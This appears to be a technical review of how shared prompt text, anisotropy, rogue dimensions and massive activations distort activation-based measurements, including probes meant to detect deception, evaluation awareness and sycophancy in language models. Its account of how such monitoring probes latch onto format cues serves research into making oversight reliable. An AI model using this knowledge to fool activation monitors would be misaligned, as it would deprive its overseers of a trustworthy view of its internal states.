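# Shared prompt text and anisotropy as confounds in activation-based safety measurements

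## How activations are compared, and what a shared prompt does to the numbers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes long lists of numbers for each word or word fragment, which anyone with the model's weights can record. AI safety researchers study these numbers because a model's written output can mislead. A model may output a false statement, or behave well only when it detects a test. If its internal numbers differ in such cases, a monitor could pick up the difference directly. Researchers have published claims, based on these numbers, that models internally recognize harmful requests, register that they are being evaluated, represent their own statements as false, or have a general disposition to misbehave.

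All of these claims depend on comparing activation vectors, which are lists of numbers, and two features of the data can distort the comparison. Experimenters usually embed the material they are studying in text that many prompts share. The vectors also tend to point in similar directions whatever the model reads, which researchers call anisotropy. Either feature can make unrelated inputs look alike or hide a real difference, and wording that differs between two groups of prompts can create a difference unrelated to the concept under study. A claim exposed to one of these problems may still be true, but checking it requires knowing what the same measurement would give if the concept were absent.

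### Activations, layers and the chat template

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. It can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

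Most safety studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, read it at 33 depths to see how the model arranges demographic groups. Robbani notes that the stream sums the output of all attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so if only a few components carry a signal, the others can dilute it.

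In models that generate text from left to right, a token can draw only on what precedes it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. Many studies use that activation to represent the prompt. Others average the activations of many tokens, which is called mean pooling. In a chat model, neither method automatically isolates the content, because a chat template puts fixed markers around the system, user and assistant turns of every conversation. (The system turn holds standing instructions from the developer.) According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. Two models tuned from the same base model can use different markers.

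Meta's *Llama 3.1* page, which documents the format for that family of open-weight models, gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. Here is the whole prompt, with the markers described in words:

| Part of the prompt, in order | Markers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for the start of the text | 1 | 0 |
| Header that names the system role | 2 | 1 |
| Two lines with the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date | 0 | 10 |
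| "You are a helpful assistant" | 0 | 5 |
| Marker for the end of a turn | 1 | 0 |
| Header that names the user role | 2 | 1 |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 0 | 6 |
| Marker for the end of a turn | 1 | 0 |
| Header that names the assistant role | 2 | 1 |

The question makes up six of the 24 words, and there are nine markers in addition to those words. Prompt scaffolding is everything around the content under study, including the template, the system prompt, any question frame and any answer format. A wrapper is one particular wording of the scaffolding.

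The example ends on a header, so its last token belongs to the template. In the template of Qwen3, another open-weight family, the last token is a line break that is identical in every prompt. Reading activations at that token can lose information. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a classifier that told short-term from long-term choices reached about 93% accuracy on the line break and 99.2% on the last token of the choice itself. Attention had carried most of the signal into the line break, but not all of it. Mean pooling can also distort comparisons. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averages over all tokens were almost perfectly similar even for random word pairs, because a single early token dominated them.

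### Four ways to compare activations

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Mean squared error depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. It averages the squared difference between two vectors over their d coordinates, |a − b|² / d, and is zero only when the vectors are identical. It has no upper limit, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the layer it comes from. That scale varies greatly between layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the length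 of the average vector grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2.

To get a difference-of-means direction, a researcher averages the activations of one set of prompts, say harmful requests, and subtracts the average of a contrasting set. Researchers can use the result as a detector, by measuring how far a new activation extends along it, or as a steering vector, by adding it to the activations during generation to change the model's behavior. When the prompts come in pairs, the average of the pairwise differences is the same vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that shuffling the pairs leaves this vector unchanged, though it changes how well the individual differences agree with it. How well the vector isolates the concept depends on how closely the two sets match in everything else. *Contrastive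 Projection* (2026) compares two ways of removing what a prompt has in common with others. A closely matched second prompt cancels the shared computation almost exactly. An average over 100 English sentences of the same length cancels it less precisely, and arbitrary web text leaves an even noisier remainder.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. A common version is logistic regression, which outputs the probability σ(w·z + b), where z is the activation after rescaling each coordinate, w holds the learned weights, b is a constant and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses such probes to find errors in a model's reasoning, gives the usual argument for keeping them linear, which is that a more flexible classifier could succeed by using a complicated boundary that corresponds to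 no direction in the residual stream. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

### What a common mean does to cosine similarity

Any activation h can be written as h = m + x, where the common mean m is the average activation over a stated set of inputs and the deviation x is the difference between h and m. Suppose two activations, h₁ = m + x₁ and h₂ = m + x₂, have deviations that are at right angles to m and have the same length |x|. Let c be the cosine between x₁ and x₂.

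Multiplying out h₁·h₂ gives four terms. The two that mix m with a deviation vanish because of the right angle, which leaves |m|² + |x|²c. By Pythagoras each activation has squared length |m|² + |x|². Dividing one by the other gives

cos(h₁, h₂) = (|m|² + |x|²c) / (|m|² + |x|²).

Only c depends on how the two inputs relate. With |m| = 10 and |x| = 3 the formula becomes (100 + 9c) / 109:

| Cosine of the deviations (c) | Cosine of the raw activations | Squared distance |
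|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.835 | 36 |
| −0.5 | 0.876 | 27 |
| 0 | 0.917 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 |

Inflation gives two inputs with unrelated deviations (c = 0) a raw cosine of 0.917, which looks like strong agreement. Even inputs with exactly opposite deviations score 0.835. The same arithmetic also causes masking, because inputs with clearly related deviations (c = 0.5) score only 0.042 higher than inputs with unrelated ones.

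The last column gives the squared distance, which is the mean squared error before division by the number of coordinates. The common mean cancels in this measure because h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Between c = −0.5 and c = 0.5, the squared distance falls by a factor of three, while the raw cosine changes by 0.083. The common mean also cancels in a difference of means. A linear probe absorbs it into the constant b, so subtracting m from every activation changes neither the ranking of the cases nor the AUROC. The common mean is therefore mainly a problem for cosines between raw activations. The other scores can still be affected by other problems, such as rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates so large or so variable that they dominate a comparison.

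In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, the typical distance from the common mean is 0.3 times the length of that mean at GPT-2's last layer, which matches the lengths of 10 and 3 in the example. The ratio is about 0.8 in GPT-2's early and middle layers, and it settles at 0.6 to 0.7 deeper in Gemma-2. At 0.8, the formula gives 0.61 for unrelated inputs and 0.80 for c = 0.5, so the distortion is much milder than in the example. These ratios also describe averages for each vocabulary item, and individual activations scatter more widely than those averages.

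Prompts that share a lot of text can inflate cosine similarity far more. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the facts. It tests Gemma-2 in 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts: three personas that flatter or give way for different reasons, and a neutral one. Linear probes told the personas apart with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward. Yet two personas in the same situation had a raw cosine of about 0.99, which would suggest that the persona barely affects the model's activations.

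Jain and colleagues attribute the high cosine to the content of the situation, which both prompts share, and subtract the neutral persona's activation for the same situation before comparing directions. The subtraction is sound, but the explanation looks incomplete, because they also report nearly the same cosine for one persona in two different situations. A large component present in every prompt would explain both results.

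### Two diagnostics for anisotropy

Two numbers indicate how large the common mean is. Random-pair cosine is the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly drawn pairs of inputs. The mean-norm ratio is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. Both are about 0 when activations point in scattered directions and 1 when they all point the same way.

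The random-pair cosine and the mean-norm ratio carry nearly the same information. If all activations have equal length, the cosine is exactly the square of the ratio. In the worked example, the ratio is 10/√109, or 0.958, and its square is 0.917, the score for unrelated inputs. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, computed both numbers for three code models, using 10,000 random pairs per layer. In CodeLlama, the ratio ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers, which predicts cosines from 0.72 to 0.98, and they measured cosines from 0.74 to 0.97.

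Both numbers depend on the prompts as well as the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.2 between the last hidden states of different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, and about 0.8 in Pythia. Yet Robbani found a mean-norm ratio of 0.95 in Mistral-7B, which implies a random-pair cosine of about 0.90. Robbani's prompts used fixed templates and differed only in the words that name a demographic group. The two studies differ in other ways as well, but one would expect a gap this large when nearly all of the prompt is template text. A random-pair cosine measured on one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to its value on another.

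The random-pair cosine μ can be used to rescale the raw scores. The decomposition above can be written as cos = μ + (1 − μ)c, so a raw score s corresponds to c = (s − μ) / (1 − μ). In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) apply this formula layer by layer, taking μ from random pairs of questions that have different answers. They pool only the question's tokens and leave out the template. They warn that the rescaling can over-amplify layers where μ is close to 1. In the worked example, the rescaling multiplies every difference by 12, including differences caused by noise.

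Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, dispute what these diagnostics measure. They use the strict definition of isotropy, which requires a covariance matrix proportional to the identity matrix, meaning equal variance in every direction and no correlations, regardless of where the mean lies. They object that random-pair cosine approaches 1 whenever the mean lies far from the origin and is 0 for any data centered on zero, whatever their shape. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), for example, subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between cluster centers in a small Pythia model from 0.362 to 0.002. By Rudman and Eickhoff's argument, subtracting the mean guarantees such a drop, and a few coordinates could still dominate afterwards. The objection is correct, so the diagnostics can show only how much a common mean inflates cosines. That is the effect at issue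 in most safety comparisons, but the diagnostics cannot show whether whitening, a stronger correction that equalizes the variance in all directions, would change the result.

The mean vector may not fully explain high average cosine. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether average cosine rises and falls with the length of the mean vector from layer to layer. They found this relation in several text models, but not in GPT-2, where they doubt that their test was suitable, or in some speech models. They did not divide the length of the mean by the typical length of an activation, so changes in scale between layers could have obscured the relation.

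### Scaffolding that stays constant and scaffolding that follows the label

If every prompt has the same wrapper, the wrapper adds to the common mean and raises all similarities. Centering subtracts the common mean, which removes the wrapper's contribution.

Suppose instead that the harmful requests are multiple-choice questions and the harmless ones are ordinary chat. Call the two formats' contributions to the activations s₁ and s₂. The difference of means now contains s₁ − s₂ whether or not harm has any effect. Centering doesn't remove this term because it shifts both groups by the same amount. A probe trained on these prompts can reach an AUROC near 1 by recognizing multiple-choice questions.

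Probes can rely on a prompt's format or on particular words instead of the property they are meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested a probe for evaluations on ordinary deployment prompts rewritten in a benchmark's format, and the probe labeled 94.5% of them as evaluations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that probes for malicious inputs can exceed 98% accuracy on data like their training data while relying on trigger words and patterns of instruction, and that such probes then fail to generalize.

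The sycophancy study could be affected by this confound, and it includes a test for it. Each persona had its own system prompt, so the 100% accuracy could in principle come from the wording of those prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore built situations that call for different kinds of sycophancy, with no persona prompt. Probes trained on these situations separated the kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, so the system prompts are unlikely to explain the whole result. Transfer between the two settings was poor at first but reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers removed an offset specific to the persona prompts. The persona prompts had therefore affected the activations, but the activations also seem to represent the kind of sycophancy itself.

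Shared prompt text can also do more than shift every activation by the same amount. Attention mixes it with the content, so the same sentence may deviate differently from the mean under a different instruction. Subtracting the mean removes only what the shared text adds equally to every prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probe directions for true and false statements across five prompt templates. Directions trained under differently worded instructions closely resembled one another, but most had low cosine similarity to the direction trained without any instruction. If the instructions had only shifted every activation equally, the direction would not have changed. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a network to generate steering vectors, found unexpected similarity between the vectors for different concepts, and it attributes this to shared prompt templates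 and linguistic structure. The similarity was much weaker in a variant that did not read the base prompt.

### Null baselines and control tasks

A null baseline is the score a procedure gives when the concept of interest is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. A simple probe on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. An untrained network preserves some information about its input words, which is often enough to predict sentiment. The paper therefore recommends comparing a probe's score with that of the same probe on a randomized network, since a score well above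 chance can be only slightly above this baseline.

The right baseline depends on the measurement. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this to judge whether steering vectors for text and images agree. The standard deviation is between 0.014 and 0.018 in its three models, and it treats any cosine above twice that as more than chance. This is a reasonable first check for steering vectors, because the common mean has canceled, but it would be useless for raw activations, since random pairs in CodeLlama already have a cosine of 0.74 or more.

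Even for directions, the random baseline may be too easy to beat, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three baselines. The first draws directions uniformly and preserves only scale. The second draws them from the eight directions in which the activations vary most. The third keeps the actual pairs of prompts but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, which preserves the data and the method while breaking the link to the label. Shuffled baselines can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studied networks that solve physics equations, found that every concept passed a shuffling test easily, because shuffling destroyed the smoothness that even an untrained network produces. It uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as its baseline.

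A probe's accuracy may also come from what the classifier itself learns rather than from what the activations represent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must assign one of 45 grammatical tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

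On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was 5.4 points more selective, possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

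The control works because its random labels follow a nuisance variable, in this case word identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes it more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. If every input got its own random label, the control would test something else, because a probe could memorize the labels in training but could not predict them better than chance on new data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the original logic to position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when the researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning do so more often. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at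 the same position, so that position no longer helps to tell them apart. All 50 probes had positive selectivity against this second control, averaging 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same design would work for prompt scaffolding. An experimenter would use many wrappers, give each one a random label, and compare how well a probe learns those labels with how well it learns the real ones. The wrappers must vary independently of the concept. If an experiment has only two wrappers and each belongs to one class, control labels that split them are either the real labels or their reverse, so the scores can't show whether the probe learned the concept or the wording around it.

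## Rogue dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied how much a word's activation depends on the sentence around it in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh calls the average cosine between a word's activations in different sentences its self-similarity. A self-similarity of 0.95 suggests that context hardly matters if random words have an average cosine of 0, but if that average is 0.99, the word's occurrences resemble each other less than unrelated words do. Ethayarajh therefore also measured each layer's anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last.

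Researchers had already found a similar problem in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the word vectors in each set share a common mean, whose length is between about a sixth and a half of the average vector's. After they subtracted the mean, about ten of 300 directions still held much of the variation, and the top two varied with word frequency. They corrected for this by subtracting the mean and removing the directions of greatest variance, about one for every hundred dimensions. Across seven sets of human similarity ratings and two sets of embeddings, this improved agreement with people by 1.7 points on average, although one of the 14 scores fell by 2.6 points.

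Ethayarajh used a simpler correction, subtracting a baseline, the random-pair cosine, from each score. Self-similarity can't exceed 1, so the corrected score can't exceed 1 minus the baseline, a limit that is close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that words in that layer are almost maximally context-specific, but the corrected score would have been low there regardless of how much their representations varied with context. Park and colleagues' rescaling avoids this limit because it also divides by 1 minus the baseline.

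### Splitting cosine by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, investigated where the high random-pair cosine comes from. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The term for coordinate i in the cosine similarity sum is that coordinate's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each contribution over many random pairs and divided it by the average cosine to get the coordinate's share of the total. With 768 coordinates, equal shares would be 0.13% each.

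The study tested BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders. All four have 12 layers and represent each token with 768 coordinates per layer. The study drew 500,000 pairs of tokens from a sample of 85,000 in random English Wikipedia articles. In XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% of the expected cosine similarity between tokens in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11.

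In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate had a share of 97.3%. Its mean was 180, while the other coordinates had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. A typical activation therefore points almost entirely along one axis, since the largest coordinate adds about 180² = 32,400 to the squared length and the other 767 together add only about 460.

Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. When they removed the five largest contributors, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They conclude that anisotropy in these models comes from a few coordinates. Ethayarajh's picture of a narrow cone might suggest instead that it is a property of the whole space.

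### Constant and variable coordinates

A large coordinate affects cosine differently depending on whether it varies. Suppose each activation in two pairs consists of one large coordinate and a remainder of length 3. The remainders have a cosine of 0.5 in the related pair and 0 in the unrelated pair. If the large coordinate is 10 in all four activations, it acts like the common mean in the earlier example. The full cosines are then 0.959 for the related pair and 0.917 for the unrelated pair, so the related pair still ranks higher. If the coordinate drops to 2 in one activation of the related pair, that pair's cosine falls to 0.65 and the ranking reverses.

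A high average cosine between random pairs doesn't distinguish these cases. The average can also miss the harmful case, because a coordinate that swings between 10 and −10 would dominate the ranking but keep the average near zero.

Timkey and van Schijndel therefore computed every pair's cosine twice, once with all coordinates and once without those that contributed most. They report r², the squared correlation between the two sets of cosines. A value near 1 means the remaining coordinates still account for the differences between pairs, and a value near 0 means those differences came from the removed coordinates.

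| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of the largest coordinate | r² without the largest | r² without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (static) | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 3 | 0.589 | 29.4% | 0.991 | 0.849 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
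| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 3 of GPT-2, the largest coordinate behaves much like a constant. It supplies 29% of the average cosine, but removing it hardly changes how pairs differ. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate accounts for nearly all the differences between pairs, even though the average cosine is lower than in any other language-model layer in the table. A comparison may therefore depend on only part of the activation even when the average cosine between random pairs is moderate.

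The low r² values are imperfect evidence about rankings, because r² compares scores rather than ranks, and a minority of extreme pairs could cause part of the effect. Timkey and van Schijndel's data make this plausible, since the rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two first-position tokens is above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Later models have a more extreme version of this pattern, known as massive activations.

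Switching to Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two activations) or mean squared error does not solve the problem. Subtracting one activation from another cancels their common mean but not the variation in a rogue dimension, and squaring the differences gives large ones extra weight. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three most variable coordinates from layer 9 of GPT-2, the r² between the original and new distances was 0.002.

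### Whether the model relies on rogue dimensions

A cosine that reflects one coordinate might still be a fair summary if models depended on their coordinates in proportion to size. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by ablation, setting one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measuring how far the model's predicted word probabilities moved over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where zeroing a rogue dimension often had more effect than zeroing an ordinary coordinate, though not as much as its share of the cosine would suggest.

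Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) got a very different result in *BERT Busters* by disabling outlier coordinates in every layer at once. Disabling two of the 768 coordinates raised cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, from 2.30 to 4.53 in BERT, from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In the BERT-family models, disabling the same number of randomly chosen coordinates made almost no difference.

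The two studies are compatible, because Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did not disrupt the model. The ablation by Timkey and van Schijndel therefore shows that a coordinate's size in a late layer poorly predicts its influence there, but not that models can do without rogue dimensions.

Even the last-layer result does not hold for every model. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed between 4 and 38 outlier coordinates in the last layers of eight newer models. Next-word prediction accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-8B, but by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In most of the models, these coordinates make frequent words such as "the" more likely to be predicted. Such a coordinate can strongly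 affect prediction and still be a poor measure of whether two prompts have related content.

Outlier coordinates can also carry information about a specific task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then classified each input using only the coordinate with the highest variance, by checking whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, average accuracy was 79.7% with this one coordinate and 81.9% with the full model. On film reviews, the figures were 91.7% and 91.8%. The drop in average accuracy was much larger in BERT (from 83.6% to 69.4%) and RoBERTa (from 88.2% to 71.2%).

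This is a good argument against deleting rogue dimensions by default, since the deleted coordinate may contain the distinction under study. It is weaker evidence that these coordinates carry such information in ordinary models, because the additional training optimized each model to separate the two classes and may have encoded the class in a coordinate that was already large. The largest of the eight models also has only about 410 million parameters.

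### Standardization and human judgments

Standardization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps every coordinate but puts them all on the same scale, so a rogue dimension no longer outweighs the rest merely because its values are large.

To test whether standardization makes cosine more informative, Timkey and van Schijndel used four datasets of human similarity ratings, covering 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and correlated the models' cosines with the ratings. Standardization improved the correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. It also removed an apparent decline in late layers, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that those layers specialize in the training task and lose general word meaning. Cosines from late layers then matched the human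 ratings about as well as those from middle layers, and sometimes better.

Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. This fits the distinction between constant and variable coordinates, because centering removes a constant offset but doesn't change the variance. Replacing each activation's values with their ranks helped in all layers, though often less than standardization.

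The test has limited bearing on safety research because it used vectors averaged over hundreds of sentences and covered only word meaning, whereas safety studies usually compare activations from single prompts. But it does show that a few coordinates can hide information in the rest of the activation.

### Disagreement over the measure

The objection that random-pair cosine mostly reflects the mean, which Rudman and Eickhoff raised in 2023, had already appeared in a paper by Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*. They proposed a replacement that depends only on how the activations vary. It uses the variances λ₁, …, λₙ along the principal directions, which are uncorrelated directions ordered from most to least variance. Their definition simplifies to

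IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1), where k = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The number k estimates how many directions the data are spread evenly across. If all n variances are equal, k is n and the score is 1. If the data vary along a single line, k is 1 and the score is 0.

By this measure, the activations of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT are extremely uneven, with scores below 0.18 in every layer. But the scores do not drop significantly from early to late layers, whereas Ethayarajh had found that anisotropy generally increases with depth. The increase is therefore in how strongly the activations share a common direction, not in how unevenly their variance is spread.

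The IsoScore paper also suggests that earlier researchers overestimated random-pair cosine because they sampled as few as 1,000 pairs. This is unconvincing because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 pairs and still found averages of 0.885 in GPT-2 and 0.981 in XLNet.

Some researchers now report both average cosine similarity and IsoScore. Meyer and Buys (2026) do so for recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, and one of their experiments shows that one measure can change without the other. When they continued training Qwen3 8B on African languages with a penalty for high cosine similarity, the average cosine similarity in its last layer fell by 0.69, but its IsoScore did not change.

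*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found that the share of variance in the single most variable coordinate predicted when cosine fails better than random-pair cosine or IsoScore did. Parupudi scored sentence pairs with 19 models and 19 similarity measures and compared the scores with reference labels for similarity, paraphrase and entailment. In nine models, measures that limit the influence of large coordinates clearly beat cosine. The size of that advantage had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of variance, compared with 0.69 for random-pair cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore. The gap between these correlations partly reflects one extreme model, GPT-2, and it narrows with rank correlation.

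The problem also occurs in models released after 2019. Qwen2.5-7B has 15% of its variance in one coordinate, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median in every model it examines. But random pairs can also have a high cosine without a rogue dimension. In E5-large, a model built for comparing texts, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, yet the most variable coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. Among the ten models with similarly even variance, Parupudi found no alternative that improved on cosine by a useful margin.

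## Massive activations on first tokens and delimiters in current models

A rogue dimension can distort a comparison between any two tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe more extreme values that occur at only a few tokens. When they ran Llama 2 7B on short sentences, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer were enormous. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The enormous activations were all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

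Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. These activations hardly depend on the input. Over 100 long texts, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear lowered the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages left it at 69%. The model therefore needs these values, but they seem to carry almost no information about the text.

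Sun and colleagues also looked for coordinates that are large at many tokens, which resemble rogue dimensions more closely than massive activations do. They found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none were coordinates where massive activations occur. A rogue dimension affects comparisons between ordinary words, so a researcher has to correct the coordinate. For a massive activation, leaving out its token may be enough, because the activation mainly affects measurements that include that token.

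### From one early layer to an attention sink

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace how massive activations form in Qwen3-4B. Up to layer 7, the first token's activation is about as long as any other. Two operations in that layer then enlarge it:

1. A normalization step divides the activation by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The first token's activation is concentrated in coordinates with large weights, so it comes out much longer than the others.
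2. The feed-forward block amplifies this vector further, making its largest values several hundred times bigger than in the previous layer.

The residual stream then carries the result forward, because each later layer adds only a comparatively small update. Qwen3-4B has no special token marking the beginning of a text, so its first token can be any word. Yet Shi and colleagues found that after layer 7 the first token's activation points in nearly the same direction for very different inputs, ranging in length from ten tokens to more than 1,000.

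The single-layer account is probably too simple. When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block from that layer, a large first-token activation still emerged in the middle layers, although it later faded. They also place the jump at different layers in closely related models, layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the first layer of Llama 3 8B could prevent the jump.

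Each attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from every available token, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Before this comparison, another normalization step shrinks the first token's ordinary coordinates relative to the massive ones, which makes its key almost the same for every text. Sun and colleagues found that this key usually gets a slightly positive score while most others get negative ones, so the first token receives most of the weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

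The sink also affects the tokens that attend to it. Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every later position, much like a constant. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe this contribution as close to zero, which would let a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged. If the contribution is not negligible, it adds to the common mean of all later tokens, and dropping the first token from the analysis does not remove it.

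### Compression as a property of the token matrix

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to an apparent compression of the whole prompt. They stack the activations of all its tokens as the rows of a matrix X. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of this matrix describe how its total squared length divides among perpendicular directions. The share of direction j is pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ², and the matrix entropy is

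H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The entropy is zero if all rows lie along one line and highest if the squared length is spread evenly over as many directions as possible.

Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The paper proves that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. The proof is short. σ₁² is the largest total squared projection of the rows onto any single direction. Projecting onto the first token's own direction already gives M from that token and αR from the rest, so the maximum can't be smaller.

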